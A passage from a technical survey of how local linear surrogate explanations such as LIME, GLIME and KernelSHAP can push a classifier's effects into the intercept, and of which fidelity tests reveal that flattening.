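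Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, identified the penalty as part of the cause. In their example, an image is divided into 20 patches and the bandwidth is 0.25. Their formula gives a copy with one patch replaced a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth, and a copy with half its patches replaced a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME keeps or replaces each patch with equal probability, so only about 2 copies in 100,000 have at most one patch replaced. With these weights, a penalty of λ = 1 dominates the fit and shrinks the coefficients close to zero. Their formula has no intercept, so the predicted output also shrinks towards zero. If the surrogate has an unpenalised intercept, its prediction moves towards the weighted average of the outputs instead.

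In experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues fitted LIME to 2,048 samples per image. At bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5 its R² was almost zero, so the surrogate predicted the classifier's outputs no better than a constant would. They also measured the overlap in the 20 highest-ranked patches between runs with different random seeds. At small bandwidths, weighting all samples equally made the ranking clearly more stable, whereas removing only the penalty helped slightly. They explain that sample weights so close to zero give the unpenalised regression almost no information to determine its solution. Because the overlap depends only on rankings, it would not reveal uniform shrinkage.

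It is doubtful that LIME's default settings flatten image explanations this severely. Tan and colleagues measured distance by counting replaced patches. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a different formula for the default weighting in LIME's code:

exp(−(1 − √(s/d))² / σ²),

where s of the d patches are present. With their default of σ² = 0.25 for images, a copy with half its patches replaced has a weight of 0.71, compared with 10⁻⁷⁰ in Tan and colleagues' formula. If σ itself is 0.25, the weight is still 0.25. Lin and colleagues calculated that with 10 to 25 features and no penalty, LIME's default weights for images, text and tables all give nearly the same coefficients as equal weights. The severe flattening therefore belongs to the weighting that Tan and colleagues describe, or to bandwidths well below the defaults in LIME's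 code.

### Sampling nearby instead of weighting

S-LIME and GLIME avoid the small weights by drawing samples differently. In one version of GLIME, each patch stays on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), and every sample has equal weight. This produces the same mix of samples as LIME's weighting, without giving most samples almost no weight. Tan and colleagues proved that a number of samples growing with exp(4/σ²) is enough for this version to converge. Their guarantee for LIME has an additional factor that grows exponentially with the number of patches. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so either method may need fewer samples.

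The table uses the shrinkage formula to give a more direct comparison. It shows how much of an unpenalised coefficient remains after shrinkage with 20 patches, 5,000 samples, λ = 1 and an unpenalised intercept. The calculation uses Tan and colleagues' weight formula, with averages in place of the random sums.

| Bandwidth | Uniform samples, unequal weights | Nearby samples, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
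| 0.25 | below 0.001% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

At a bandwidth of 0.5, sampling nearby restores almost the whole effect. At 0.25 it fails, because it replaces any given patch only once in about nine million samples. Nearly every sample is then the original image, and the effect of replacing a patch cannot be estimated from identical samples, however heavily they are weighted.

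Numerical features have the same limitation. For tabular data, Gaudel and colleagues add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the explained input. They state that if the classifier is smooth, the coefficients approach its true slopes as σ shrinks, but their argument does not include a ridge penalty. Szz is about nσ² for n samples, so with 5,000 samples, a ridge penalty of λ = 1 preserves 98% of a slope at σ = 0.1 but only 33% at σ = 0.01. To keep the shrinkage constant as σ falls, λ has to fall in proportion to nσ².

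### Narrow neighbourhoods without a penalty

If the fit has an intercept and no penalty, narrowing the neighbourhood does not drive the coefficients to zero. Lin and colleagues argue that the coefficients instead approach the leave-one-out effects, the changes in output from switching off one feature while keeping the others on. They did not prove this, but in their numerical calculations, LIME's coefficients approached those effects as the bandwidth fell.

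Counting equations explains why. As the bandwidth shrinks, the copy with every feature on gets by far the most weight, followed by the d copies with a single feature off. These are d + 1 samples for d + 1 unknowns, so the surrogate can match all of them exactly:

b₀ + Σ bⱼ = f(all on),

b₀ + Σ bⱼ − bₖ = f(all on except k), for each feature k.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives bₖ = f(all on) − f(all on except k). This holds even when the weights of the single-feature copies are tiny, because no other term in the objective shifts bₖ away from this value.

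In the running example, the model outputs 0.88 at (0.5, 0.8), 0.68 when x₁ drops to zero and 0.80 when x₂ does. The unpenalised surrogate therefore has coefficients of 0.20 and 0.08 on the on/off features and an intercept of 0.60. With any fixed ridge penalty, the coefficients instead go to zero and the intercept goes to 0.88 as the single-feature copies lose their weight.

Garreau and von Luxburg state in one passage that even unpenalised coefficients go to zero with the bandwidth. This conflicts with their own result for linear classifiers, in which the coefficients do not depend on the bandwidth. Expanding their general formula for small bandwidths also gives leave-one-out effects as the coefficients. The effect for feature k is the average output with every feature in its bin minus the average with only feature k outside its bin. Their plots do show coefficients vanishing at small bandwidths,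 but they ran those experiments with the default penalty of 1, which would itself make the coefficients vanish.

Removing the penalty recovers the leave-one-out effects only if the samples include copies with a single feature off and those copies have nonzero weight. A random sample may contain no such copies, and a computer rounds extremely small weights to exactly zero. In either case, the data no longer determine the effects, and the answer depends on which of the equally good fits the software returns.

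### Coefficients that cancel through binning

Tabular LIME can lose a feature's effect even without a penalty or a narrow neighbourhood, if the average output is the same inside and outside the explained input's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear function of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an input near the centre. LIME found the effects with four bins per feature, but with five bins every coefficient was close to zero.

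The coefficient changes with the number of bins because it measures the difference between the average of the input's bin and the average of the others. Five equal bins have averages of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is in the middle bin, and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is 0. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input in the third bin differs from the average of the others by 3.33, so a feature with a slope of 1 gets a coefficient of 3.33.

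Under the weighting scheme in Garreau and von Luxburg's other paper, a particular bandwidth can also make a coefficient disappear. They explained the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ with unpenalised least squares. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared while that of x₁ remained. Changing the bins or the bandwidth can repair such a case, but removing the penalty cannot.

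### All-zero explanations in a 2026 system

TICL³ (Eisenberg et al., 2026) fits linear rules to the probabilities of a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance to make predictions on new tables from labelled examples without further training. One variant, called regional anchors, prepares up to 64 linear models, each fitted to the 200 training rows nearest to a chosen anchor row in the foundation model's internal representations. For a new input, the variant blends the coefficients and intercepts of the eight most similar anchors.

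The resulting explanation was all zero for 73.3% of inputs in synthetic tasks and for the 43.8% of real inputs mentioned earlier. Because the blending weights are all positive, an all-zero explanation means that, barring exact cancellation, all eight anchor models had only zero coefficients for the predicted class. The synthetic explanations that were not all zero typically contained a single feature.

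This barely showed in accuracy. Across four collections of classification datasets, the regional variant stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the main variant, which adds a shared linear model to each local rule. The contrast is clearer on the synthetic tasks, where Eisenberg and colleagues knew which features had generated each label. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well its selected features matched the true ones.

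| Synthetic tasks | Main variant | Regional anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.706 | 0.710 |
| Mean match with the true features | 0.539 | 0.095 |

Eisenberg and colleagues attribute the empty explanations to an L1 penalty ten times as large as the main variant's and to the lack of a shared model. The sample weights in each fit add up to one, so small total weight cannot be the cause. Neither variant penalises the intercept.

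The objective halves the squared error, so the L1 threshold equals the L1 coefficient, which is 0.025 for regional anchors and 0.0025 for the main variant. An anchor model's coefficients for a class are all zero exactly when no feature's weighted covariance with that class's probability exceeds 0.025 in absolute value. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1 that is uncorrelated with the others, the penalty removes any effect up to 2.5 percentage points of probability per unit. If the feature has a standard deviation of only 0.5 among the 200 neighbours, the same slope produces a quarter of the covariance, so the cut-off rises to 10 percentage points per unit.

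Empty explanations are even more likely when the foundation model is confident. If its probabilities in a region have a standard deviation of 0.02, no feature with a standard deviation of 1 or less can reach the threshold, including one that predicts the probability perfectly. With the main variant's smaller penalty, such a feature would enter the surrogate once its correlation with the probability exceeded about 0.13.

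The two reasons are hard to separate from these results because the variants also differ in neighbourhood size and blending, and because a version with the smaller penalty but no shared model still left 32% of real inputs without an explanation. The design of the synthetic tasks is another possible cause. Three of the four use products or squares of features, such as x₁x₂, that are symmetric around zero. Over a neighbourhood also symmetric around zero, x₁x₂ has no covariance with either x₁ or x₂, so a linear fit would give both features a coefficient of zero even without a penalty.

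## When a large constant is correct, and how to test it

Some surrogates with a large intercept and very small coefficients are correct. The classifier may be flat around the explained input, or its output may contain a large constant that no feature affects. To distinguish these cases from intercept absorption, we have to compare the coefficients with the classifier's response to changes in the features, which many common tests of explanations do not do.

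### Saturated probabilities

When a classifier is almost certain of a class, the predicted probability p has little room to rise, so small changes in the features barely affect it. The same changes can have a large effect on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. A feature with a coefficient of b on the log-odds scale has a slope of b·p(1 − p) on the probability scale. For b = 2, that slope is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0198 at p = 0.99.

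The table shows a one-feature classifier with log-odds 2x. On the log-odds scale, the faithful surrogate has an intercept of 0 and a coefficient of 2 at every input. On the probability scale, it is the tangent to the probability curve, so its intercept and coefficient change with the input.

| x | Probability | Coefficient on the probability scale | Intercept on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
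| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.10 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.702 |
| 2.30 | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.945 |
| 3.45 | 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.992 |

At p = 0.99 the intercept accounts for 95% of the predicted probability, and the surrogate is still correct because the curve is nearly flat close to that point. The curve is steeper farther away, so lowering x by 1 reduces the probability to 0.93, a drop three times as large as the slope at p = 0.99 predicts.

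Saturation is a common reason for explaining logits instead of probabilities. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, has an example in which the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is zero for both features. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, up from 0.5 at the baseline, and x₁ gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100), x₁ adds twice as much to the log-odds, but its contribution to the probability falls to 0.25 because the two features split the same rise.

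*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for the opposite choice. With several classes, softmax computes each probability from all the logits. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probability, although its coefficient for each logit may be large. Gradients of the probability automatically account for the other classes. DeepLIFT deals with such shared effects by normalising contributions across the classes. The log-odds of one class against all the others also avoid the problem, because they depend only on that class's probability.

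Whether to fit the surrogate to probabilities or log-odds depends on the question. If a user wants to know whether a small change would alter the reported probability, near-zero coefficients at p = 0.99 are correct. Finding which features made the classifier so certain requires log-odds. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits linear surrogates to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to its response, and uses log-odds as the target because probabilities are bounded. The drawback is that a move from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as a move from 0.5 to 0.909, so a surrogate may fit differences that no user would notice.

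Changing the scale can also reorder the features. For a single input, the chain rule multiplies every log-odds slope by the same p(1 − p), so ranking features by slope gives the same order on both scales. Averaging over many inputs can give different orders, because inputs with near-certain predictions contribute almost nothing to the average on the probability scale. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives an example in which summary plots of one model's log-odds and probability attributions order the important features differently. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) accordingly lists the score to be explained among five things that an attribution for a language model must specify.

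### Constants added to the classifier

In the running example, the classifier's output near (0.5, 0.8) is 0.6 + 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂. If we add 10 to this output, the faithful surrogate keeps its coefficients of 0.4 and 0.1, and its intercept rises to 10.6. The intercept's share of the prediction rises from 68% to 97%, although the features have the same effects.

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, proved that LIME treats an added constant in this way. They wanted to explain anomalies, such as a building whose energy use differs greatly from a model's prediction. They therefore considered applying LIME to the deviation f(x) − y, where y is the observed value, instead of to f(x). With N altered copies xₙ of the input, LIME then minimises

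(1/N) Σ (f(xₙ) − y − β₀ − Σ βⱼxₙⱼ)² + ν Σ |βⱼ|,

where ν is the strength of an L1 penalty. For a given anomaly, y is a fixed number. Combining it with β₀ turns the expression into LIME's objective for f itself, with y + β₀ as the intercept. The same coefficients minimise both, and only the intercept changes.

Idé and Abe call LIME "deviation-agnostic" for this reason. They consider this a defect because the coefficients stay the same no matter how anomalous the observation is. It is an advantage when explaining the classifier's own output, since a constant that no feature affects belongs in the intercept.

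The proof requires an unpenalised intercept. If the penalty includes the intercept, adding a constant to the output can change the coefficients. In the running example, the solution with the smallest L2 norm is proportional to the output, so adding 10 raises the coefficient of x₁ from 0.233 to 2.88 and that of x₂ from 0.372 to 4.61. One can test for this by adding a constant to the training targets, refitting, and seeing whether the coefficients change. This test can reveal misplaced effects but not complete absorption, because coefficients of zero may stay at zero.

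### Large biases in ReLU networks

A ReLU network consists of linear layers separated by units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. For a given input, each unit is either on or off, so the network reduces to a linear formula, F(x) = Wx + b, where W is the network's gradient and b combines the bias terms of all the layers. The formula is exact for nearby inputs that leave the same units on.

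A network with two such units, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x − 1), shows how a large b can arise. Between −2 and 1, its output is x + 2. Above 1, both units are on and the output is always 3, so the exact local formula at x = 4 has an intercept of 3 and a coefficient of 0.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, extracted W and b from older image classifiers and measured how accurately each alone predicted the class.

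| Images | Network | Full formula | Wx alone | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet18 | 92.2% | 18.2% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | ResNet18 | 76.4% | 13.4% | 59.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.6% | 58.9% |

The b in these formulas varies with the photograph, which determines which units are on. A true constant would give every photograph the same class. The intercept of a weight-generating network also varies with its input, but here W is the network's true gradient, so these formulas are not cases of intercept absorption, however large b is. The low accuracy of Wx means that the gradient multiplied by the pixel values is a poor summary of the decision. That accuracy also depends on which pixel value counts as zero.

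In the larger networks the convolutional layers have no biases, and b comes from batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales each layer's values. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. This ruined most of them, and every network sensitive to the change used batch normalisation.

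Even so, these networks can learn to work without biases. When Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced the biases of two networks to zero and fine-tuned the other weights, VGG-16 recovered its full performance and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its performance. Two networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore have very different intercepts. Removing the biases made ResNet-50's signed attribution maps more accurate, but hardly improved the best maps of important regions.

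Another option is to divide b among the features. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of methods that do this. The constant then disappears from the explanation, but each feature's share depends on the method's rule for dividing b.

### Four surrogates for comparing the tests

The next table shows the results of several tests on four surrogates for the running example. All four surrogates give exactly 0.88 at (0.5, 0.8). The shrunken surrogate has coefficients a tenth of the correct size, and the misplaced one is the solution with the smallest L2 norm. The R² and infidelity calculations assume that both features vary independently and by equal amounts around the explained input.

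| | Faithful | Shrunken | Absorbed | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.600 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.466 |
| Coefficient of x₁ | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Coefficient of x₂ | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.372 |
| Error at the explained input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R² nearby | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Predicted change if x₁ rises by 0.1 (true change 0.040) | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.023 |
| Predicted change if x₂ rises by 0.1 (true change 0.010) | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.037 |
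| Infidelity divided by the variance of the changes | 0 | 0.138 | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Rank correlation with the true effects | 1 | 1 | undefined | −1 |

### Error at the explained input

The simplest test is to compare the surrogate's output with the classifier's at the explained input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calls an exact match there the anchoring constraint and identifies it with Lundberg and Lee's "local accuracy". Some explanations fail to meet it, such as those that keep only the largest few contributions, because dropping the rest changes the sum.

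*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) reports a clear failure of LIME on a classifier trained on simulated data. For an input with a median prediction, the classifier's output was 0.30 and the surrogate's was 0.47. The test can find such errors, but all four surrogates in the table pass it. A weight-generating network's accuracy on held-out data has the same limitation.

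### R² against a constant

R² compares the surrogate's squared error over a neighbourhood with the error of the best constant:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that a negative score means the surrogate is worse than a constant. Since an absorbed surrogate is itself a constant, it cannot score above 0.

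The comparison with a constant is essential. If the features in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.05, the absorbed surrogate's typical error is only 0.02. That looks small next to an output of 0.88, but R² shows that it is as large as the variation the surrogate should have explained.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* treats a high local R² as evidence that LIME's coefficients represent the classifier's behaviour well. This is too generous, because R² can be high even when the coefficients are much too small. If the true relationship is linear and every coefficient is a fraction k of its correct size, R² is 1 − (1 − k)², provided the intercept compensates. Coefficients half the correct size therefore still give an R² of 0.75. R² can also be high for the wrong coefficients if features vary together. If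 x₁ and x₂ always rise and fall by the same amount, coefficients of 0 and 0.5 fit the running example perfectly.

A low R² is also hard to interpret, because it may mean either that the surrogate is flattened or that the classifier is too curved for any linear formula to fit. When the classifier is completely flat, R² is undefined because its denominator is zero. For one input with a high prediction, Hall's surrogate had an intercept of 0.76 out of a predicted 0.86 and an R² of 0.40, and it gave the largest contribution to a feature that was pure noise. We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether LIME or the classifier was at fault. Hall recommends always checking both the fit and the intercept, partly because unrealistic altered samples can produce an unrealistic intercept.

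Fitting an unpenalised linear regression to the same samples can resolve the ambiguity. If the regression's R² is much higher than the original surrogate's, the surrogate was flattened or misplaced. If it is equally low, the relationship is not linear over that neighbourhood.

### Finite differences

The finite-difference test measures the classifier's local effects directly. For a numerical feature j and a step h, it compares the coefficient bⱼ with

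[f(x with xⱼ raised by h) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by h)] / 2h.

For an on/off feature, the test compares bⱼ with the drop in output from switching that feature off. With p numerical features, it needs 2p runs of the classifier. In the running example, the test gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the absorbed, shrunken and misplaced surrogates all fail.

The altered input has to go through the whole classifier. This matters for weight-generating networks and for TICL³, where changing a feature can change which rows the system retrieves and which coefficients it fits. Eisenberg and colleagues, who developed TICL³, therefore rerun the entire system for each altered input in their evaluation.

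The step size needs care. Hammer and colleagues warn that the exact gradient of a deep network may reflect rapid, noisy fluctuations instead of the broader trend. For a decision tree, a very small step usually produces no change in the output, which changes only at thresholds. A very large step averages over curvature. In Hammer and colleagues' two-feature test, the plain network's typical error was about 0.04. A step of 0.5 in x₁ changes the true function by 0.33, well above that error, while the network's formula predicts a change of −0.002.

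Changing features one at a time can miss effects that depend on several of them. Suppose a filter marks a comment as spam if it contains either of two words, and a comment contains both. Deleting one word changes nothing, so both finite differences are zero, but deleting both words reverses the decision. An unpenalised LIME fit that weights all four combinations equally gives each word a coefficient of 0.5. Both results are correct. The finite difference measures the effect of deleting one word from the present comment, while the LIME coefficient averages that word's effect over comments with and without the other word.

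### Infidelity and the size of the change

Infidelity extends the finite-difference test to random changes in many features at once. For a random change I, it is the average of

(Σ bⱼIⱼ − [f(x + I) − f(x)])².

If the classifier is linear nearby, with slopes aⱼ, and the changes are independent with variance s², this equals s² Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)². Because of the factor s², smaller test changes make the same useless explanation look better. The absorbed surrogate's infidelity is 0.0017 at s = 0.1 and 0.000017 at s = 0.01. Dividing by s² gives 0.17 in both cases.

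Even the scaled value depends on the units of the output. Dividing instead by the average squared change in the classifier's output gives the share of the response that the surrogate misses. This share is 0 for the faithful surrogate, 0.81 for the shrunken one and 1 for any surrogate with zero coefficients.

Hammer and colleagues also use an unscaled version as a validation measure. They place artificial points at random positions between an input and neighbours of the same class, or with a similar target value. They then compare the network's output at each point with the prediction of the formula generated for the original input. The average squared gap is usually larger when neighbours are farther away, so values from different datasets are not comparable.

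To choose their training settings, Hammer and colleagues convert this measure into a ratio, I₀/(I + I₀), where I₀ is the infidelity of the uncorrected network and I that of the corrected one. The ratio is 0.5 if the correction makes no difference and 1 if the corrected explanations are perfect. Because it measures improvement over the uncorrected network, a network whose explanations were already good may score close to 0.5. A high ratio doesn't show that predictions are accurate, since a network whose output never changes could have zero infidelity. To balance interpretability against predictive performance, they choose the setting with the highest weighted average of the ratio and a performance score.

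### Feature deletion

Deletion tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k highest-scoring passages and record the drop in the log-probability of the original response. A large drop indicates that the explanation found influential passages. The test uses the scores only to rank passages for removal, so changing their size without changing the ranking doesn't affect the result.

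The replacement value can determine the test's outcome. In the running example, replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 0.20, compared with 0.08 for x₂. If each feature is instead replaced with its average, 0.5 for both, replacing x₁ changes nothing because it already has that value. The test then favours the misplaced surrogate, which ranks x₂ first.

Removing features may also create inputs unlike any the classifier has seen. Wang and colleagues point out that the output may then fall because the input is unusual, rather than because important features are missing. Grabska-Barwińska makes the same criticism of tests that mask parts of images and proposes a control. It alters an image until its predicted class changes, first following the image's own explanation and then following explanations of other images. Explanations of other images have similar visual patterns, so a difference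 between the results is better evidence that the explanation fits this image. The control would still not detect a uniform reduction in all the explanation's values.

### Rankings, correlations and normalised scores

On artificial tasks with known effects, researchers often measure the correlation or rank correlation between those effects and the explanation. Shrinking every coefficient by the same factor changes neither measure, so the shrunken surrogate scores 1 on both.

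Comparing predictions instead of coefficients does not help if the comparison uses ranks. The linear datamodeling score in *ContextCite* adds up an explanation's scores for the passages in each of several random subsets, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities the language model gives the original response. Dividing every passage's score by 100 would not change this correlation.

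*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists four measures of fidelity: region perturbation, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimation and infidelity. As usually defined, region perturbation depends on the order of the features, and faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimation are both correlations, so only infidelity would show an error if every coefficient were ten times too small.

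Normalising an explanation also hides the size of its coefficients. Eisenberg and colleagues divide each explanation by the sum of its absolute values before measuring how much explanations vary between similar inputs. The faithful coefficients (0.4, 0.1) and the shrunken ones (0.04, 0.01) both become (0.8, 0.2). Stretching each heatmap's values to the full colour range has the same effect. Without normalisation, absorption can improve a stability score, because explanations that are always zero never vary.

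### Excluded explanations and zero scores

When every coefficient is zero, correlations and normalised scores are undefined. Evaluators can exclude these cases or give them a score of zero, and the choice can greatly change the result.

Eisenberg and colleagues used both approaches. On synthetic tasks, they gave an all-zero explanation the lowest possible score for matching the true features. The regional-anchors variant's average of 0.095 therefore includes a zero for each of its many empty explanations. Excluding these would have raised the average to about 0.36.

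A score of zero can be unfair, though, because the true features on these tasks are the ones that generated the label, and some of them have little local effect. For instance, one feature only determines which of two rules generates the label, but it counts as a true feature for every input in three of the tasks, even if all the nearby rows follow the same rule.

For real data, Eisenberg and colleagues excluded undefined scores. Their deletion test replaces up to ten features, highest-ranked first, with their training averages and records the total fall in the predicted class's probability after each replacement. The score is the rank correlation between the number of replacements and the total fall. They say this score measures how consistently the probability falls, so a series of tiny drops can score highly.

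The table compares three versions of the system on 500 inputs. The last column is a rough recalculation that weights all inputs equally and counts excluded inputs as zero.

| Version | Nonzero explanations | Inputs with a valid score | Deletion score | Score with exclusions as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main variant | 100% | 488 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Same settings, no shared model | 68% | 336 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
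| Regional anchors | 55% | 277 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The first two versions have almost equal published deletion scores, although one of them gives no explanation for a third of the inputs. Eisenberg and colleagues report the share of nonzero explanations beside the scores, so the difference is visible. In their main comparison of ten explanation methods, they used only inputs for which every method had a valid score, which left 422 of the 500 for the deletion test. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may exclude the inputs on which some methods produced no explanation.

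A deletion score can be undefined even when the explanation is nonzero. All 12 undefined scores in the main variant were of this kind, because the recorded fall in probability stayed constant as the test replaced more features. A count of undefined scores therefore combines empty explanations with classifiers that did not respond to further deletions.

### Separating a flat classifier from a flattened surrogate

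The following procedure checks the classifier before judging the surrogate.

1. Choose probability or log-odds, and decide what change in the output is large enough to matter.
2. Multiply each coefficient by a realistic change in its feature, such as the feature's standard deviation among similar inputs. The result is the change in output that the surrogate predicts, whatever the units or baseline.
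3. Make the same changes to the input, one feature at a time and in both directions, and run the complete classifier each time. Repeat this with smaller and larger steps, and with several features changed together.
4. If the output never changes by the chosen amount, the classifier is flat over that range and the small coefficients are correct. On the probability scale, repeat the test with log-odds to see whether saturation is the cause.
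5. If only joint changes move the output, the features interact or can substitute for one another. Coefficients near zero are then correct for single changes, but the explanation should mention the joint effect.
6. If single changes move the output and the surrogate predicts almost no change, fit an unpenalised linear regression to fresh samples from the same range. If the effects return, the original fit flattened them. If they do not, they curve or cancel over that range, and the surrogate needs a smaller neighbourhood or a nonlinear term.

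Whether a large constant is correct can depend on the distance tested. For the classifier with log-odds of 2x, at a probability of 0.99, suppose that a change of 0.01 in probability matters. Lowering x by 0.1 reduces the probability by 0.002, so the small coefficient is correct at that distance. Lowering x by 1 reduces it by 0.06, and the same coefficient would mislead a user who needs to know about changes of that size.

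## Fixing the constant before the fit

Intercept absorption can occur only when the intercept is free to take any value, so an analyst can prevent it by restricting the intercept before fitting the coefficients. The analyst can omit the intercept, penalise it, or set it to the classifier's output at a baseline. Some methods instead require the surrogate's output to equal the classifier's at the explained input.

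The table shows these options applied to the running example. Every surrogate in it gives the correct output of 0.88 at (0.5, 0.8). Each row below the row of true values shows the solution with the smallest squared penalty.

| Treatment of the intercept | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | Total credited to the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True local values | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.280 |
| Free, with equality at the explained input | 0.880 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
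| Penalised as heavily as the coefficients | 0.466 | 0.233 | 0.372 | 0.414 |
| Penalised ten times as heavily | 0.089 | 0.444 | 0.711 | 0.791 |
| Left out | 0 | 0.494 | 0.791 | 0.880 |
| Fixed at 0.6, the output at (0, 0) | 0.600 | 0.157 | 0.252 | 0.280 |

Requiring the surrogate to match the classifier at the explained input does not help by itself, because b₀ = f(x) with zero coefficients meets this requirement for any classifier. Fixing the intercept at 0.6 gives the features the right total contribution but still ranks them wrongly, because minimising the squared penalty again makes the coefficients proportional to the feature values.

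### Leaving out or penalising the intercept

Without an intercept, a surrogate whose coefficients are all zero can match the output only if the output is zero. The features therefore also receive credit for the part of the output that none of them affects, which is the opposite error to absorption.

Taking more samples does not correct this error. Suppose each feature in the running example is either on, with its present value, or off, with a value of zero. The four combinations give outputs of 0.60, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.88. An unpenalised least-squares fit without an intercept gives the features coefficients of 0.60 and 0.48, each 0.40 larger than the real effects of 0.20 and 0.08. If the classifier always output 0.6, the same fit would give each feature a coefficient of 0.40, although neither has any effect.

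Sometimes the remaining features can replace the missing intercept. If a table codes a category as several on/off columns, exactly one is on for each input, so equal coefficients on all of them add the same amount whatever the category, just as an intercept would. A network that generates the coefficients can vary this amount from input to input, which lets it absorb the prediction again.

A penalty on the intercept gives results between these extremes. If the squared penalty is κ times as heavy on the intercept as on the coefficients, the intercept's share of the output is 1/(1 + κ‖x‖²). A κ of about 0.52 happens to give the correct intercept of 0.6, but the coefficients are still the wrong ones from the table's last row. With an L1 penalty, the change is abrupt, with all the weight on the intercept when κ is below 1.25 and on x₂ when it is above.

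### Taking the constant from a baseline

The classifier's output at a baseline c is a less arbitrary value for the constant. The surrogate becomes

g(x) = f(c) + Σ bⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ),

and matching the output at x requires

Σ bⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ) = f(x) − f(c).

If every coefficient is zero, the left side is zero, so the absorbed solution is impossible unless the classifier gives the same output at the input and the baseline. In the running example with a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions must add up to 0.28. The smallest solution divides this into 0.079 for x₁ and 0.201 for x₂, almost the reverse of the true 0.20 and 0.08.

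In a regression on many samples, a fixed constant can also undo some of the flattening that a ridge penalty causes. Take the earlier classifier with output 0.5 + 0.4z, and fix the intercept at 0.5. The ridge coefficient is then

b = 0.4 · P / (P + λ),

where P is the total weight of the samples with z on. With 500 such samples of weight 1 and λ = 1, b is 0.399, however little weight the other samples have. With a free intercept, the coefficient fell to 0.00002 when the other samples had almost no weight.

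If every sample has a weight of only 0.001, P is 0.5 and the coefficient still shrinks to 0.133. But the surrogate's prediction with z on is 0.63 instead of 0.90, so comparing outputs reveals the problem.

When there are several features, samples with all of them on determine only the sum of their coefficients. In the running example, a weak ridge penalty would then split 0.28 evenly, giving each feature 0.14. Splitting it correctly requires samples with some features off.

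### How KernelSHAP fits its surrogate

KernelSHAP combines a fixed constant with such samples. Lundberg and Lee designed it as a form of LIME whose coefficients are Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature switches on, across all the orders in which the features could switch on.

1. Choose a baseline. For any subset S of the d features, let v(S) be the classifier's output when the features in S keep their values and the others take their baseline values. With a set of background rows instead of one baseline, v(S) is the average output over those rows.
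2. Run the classifier with no features on, which gives v(∅), and with all of them on, which gives f(x).
3. Sample other subsets and run the classifier on each. In the regression, a subset of s features has the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size.
4. Fit φ₀ + Σ φⱼzⱼ to the outputs by weighted least squares, where zⱼ is 1 if feature j is on and 0 otherwise. The fit must satisfy φ₀ = v(∅) and Σ φⱼ = f(x) − v(∅), with the second sum running over the features only.

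The two constraints arise because the empty and full subsets have infinite weight. Lundberg and Lee use them to eliminate two unknowns before the fit. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), the standard software enforces the constraints with Lagrange multipliers. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) describes a version that instead gives the two subsets a very large finite weight.

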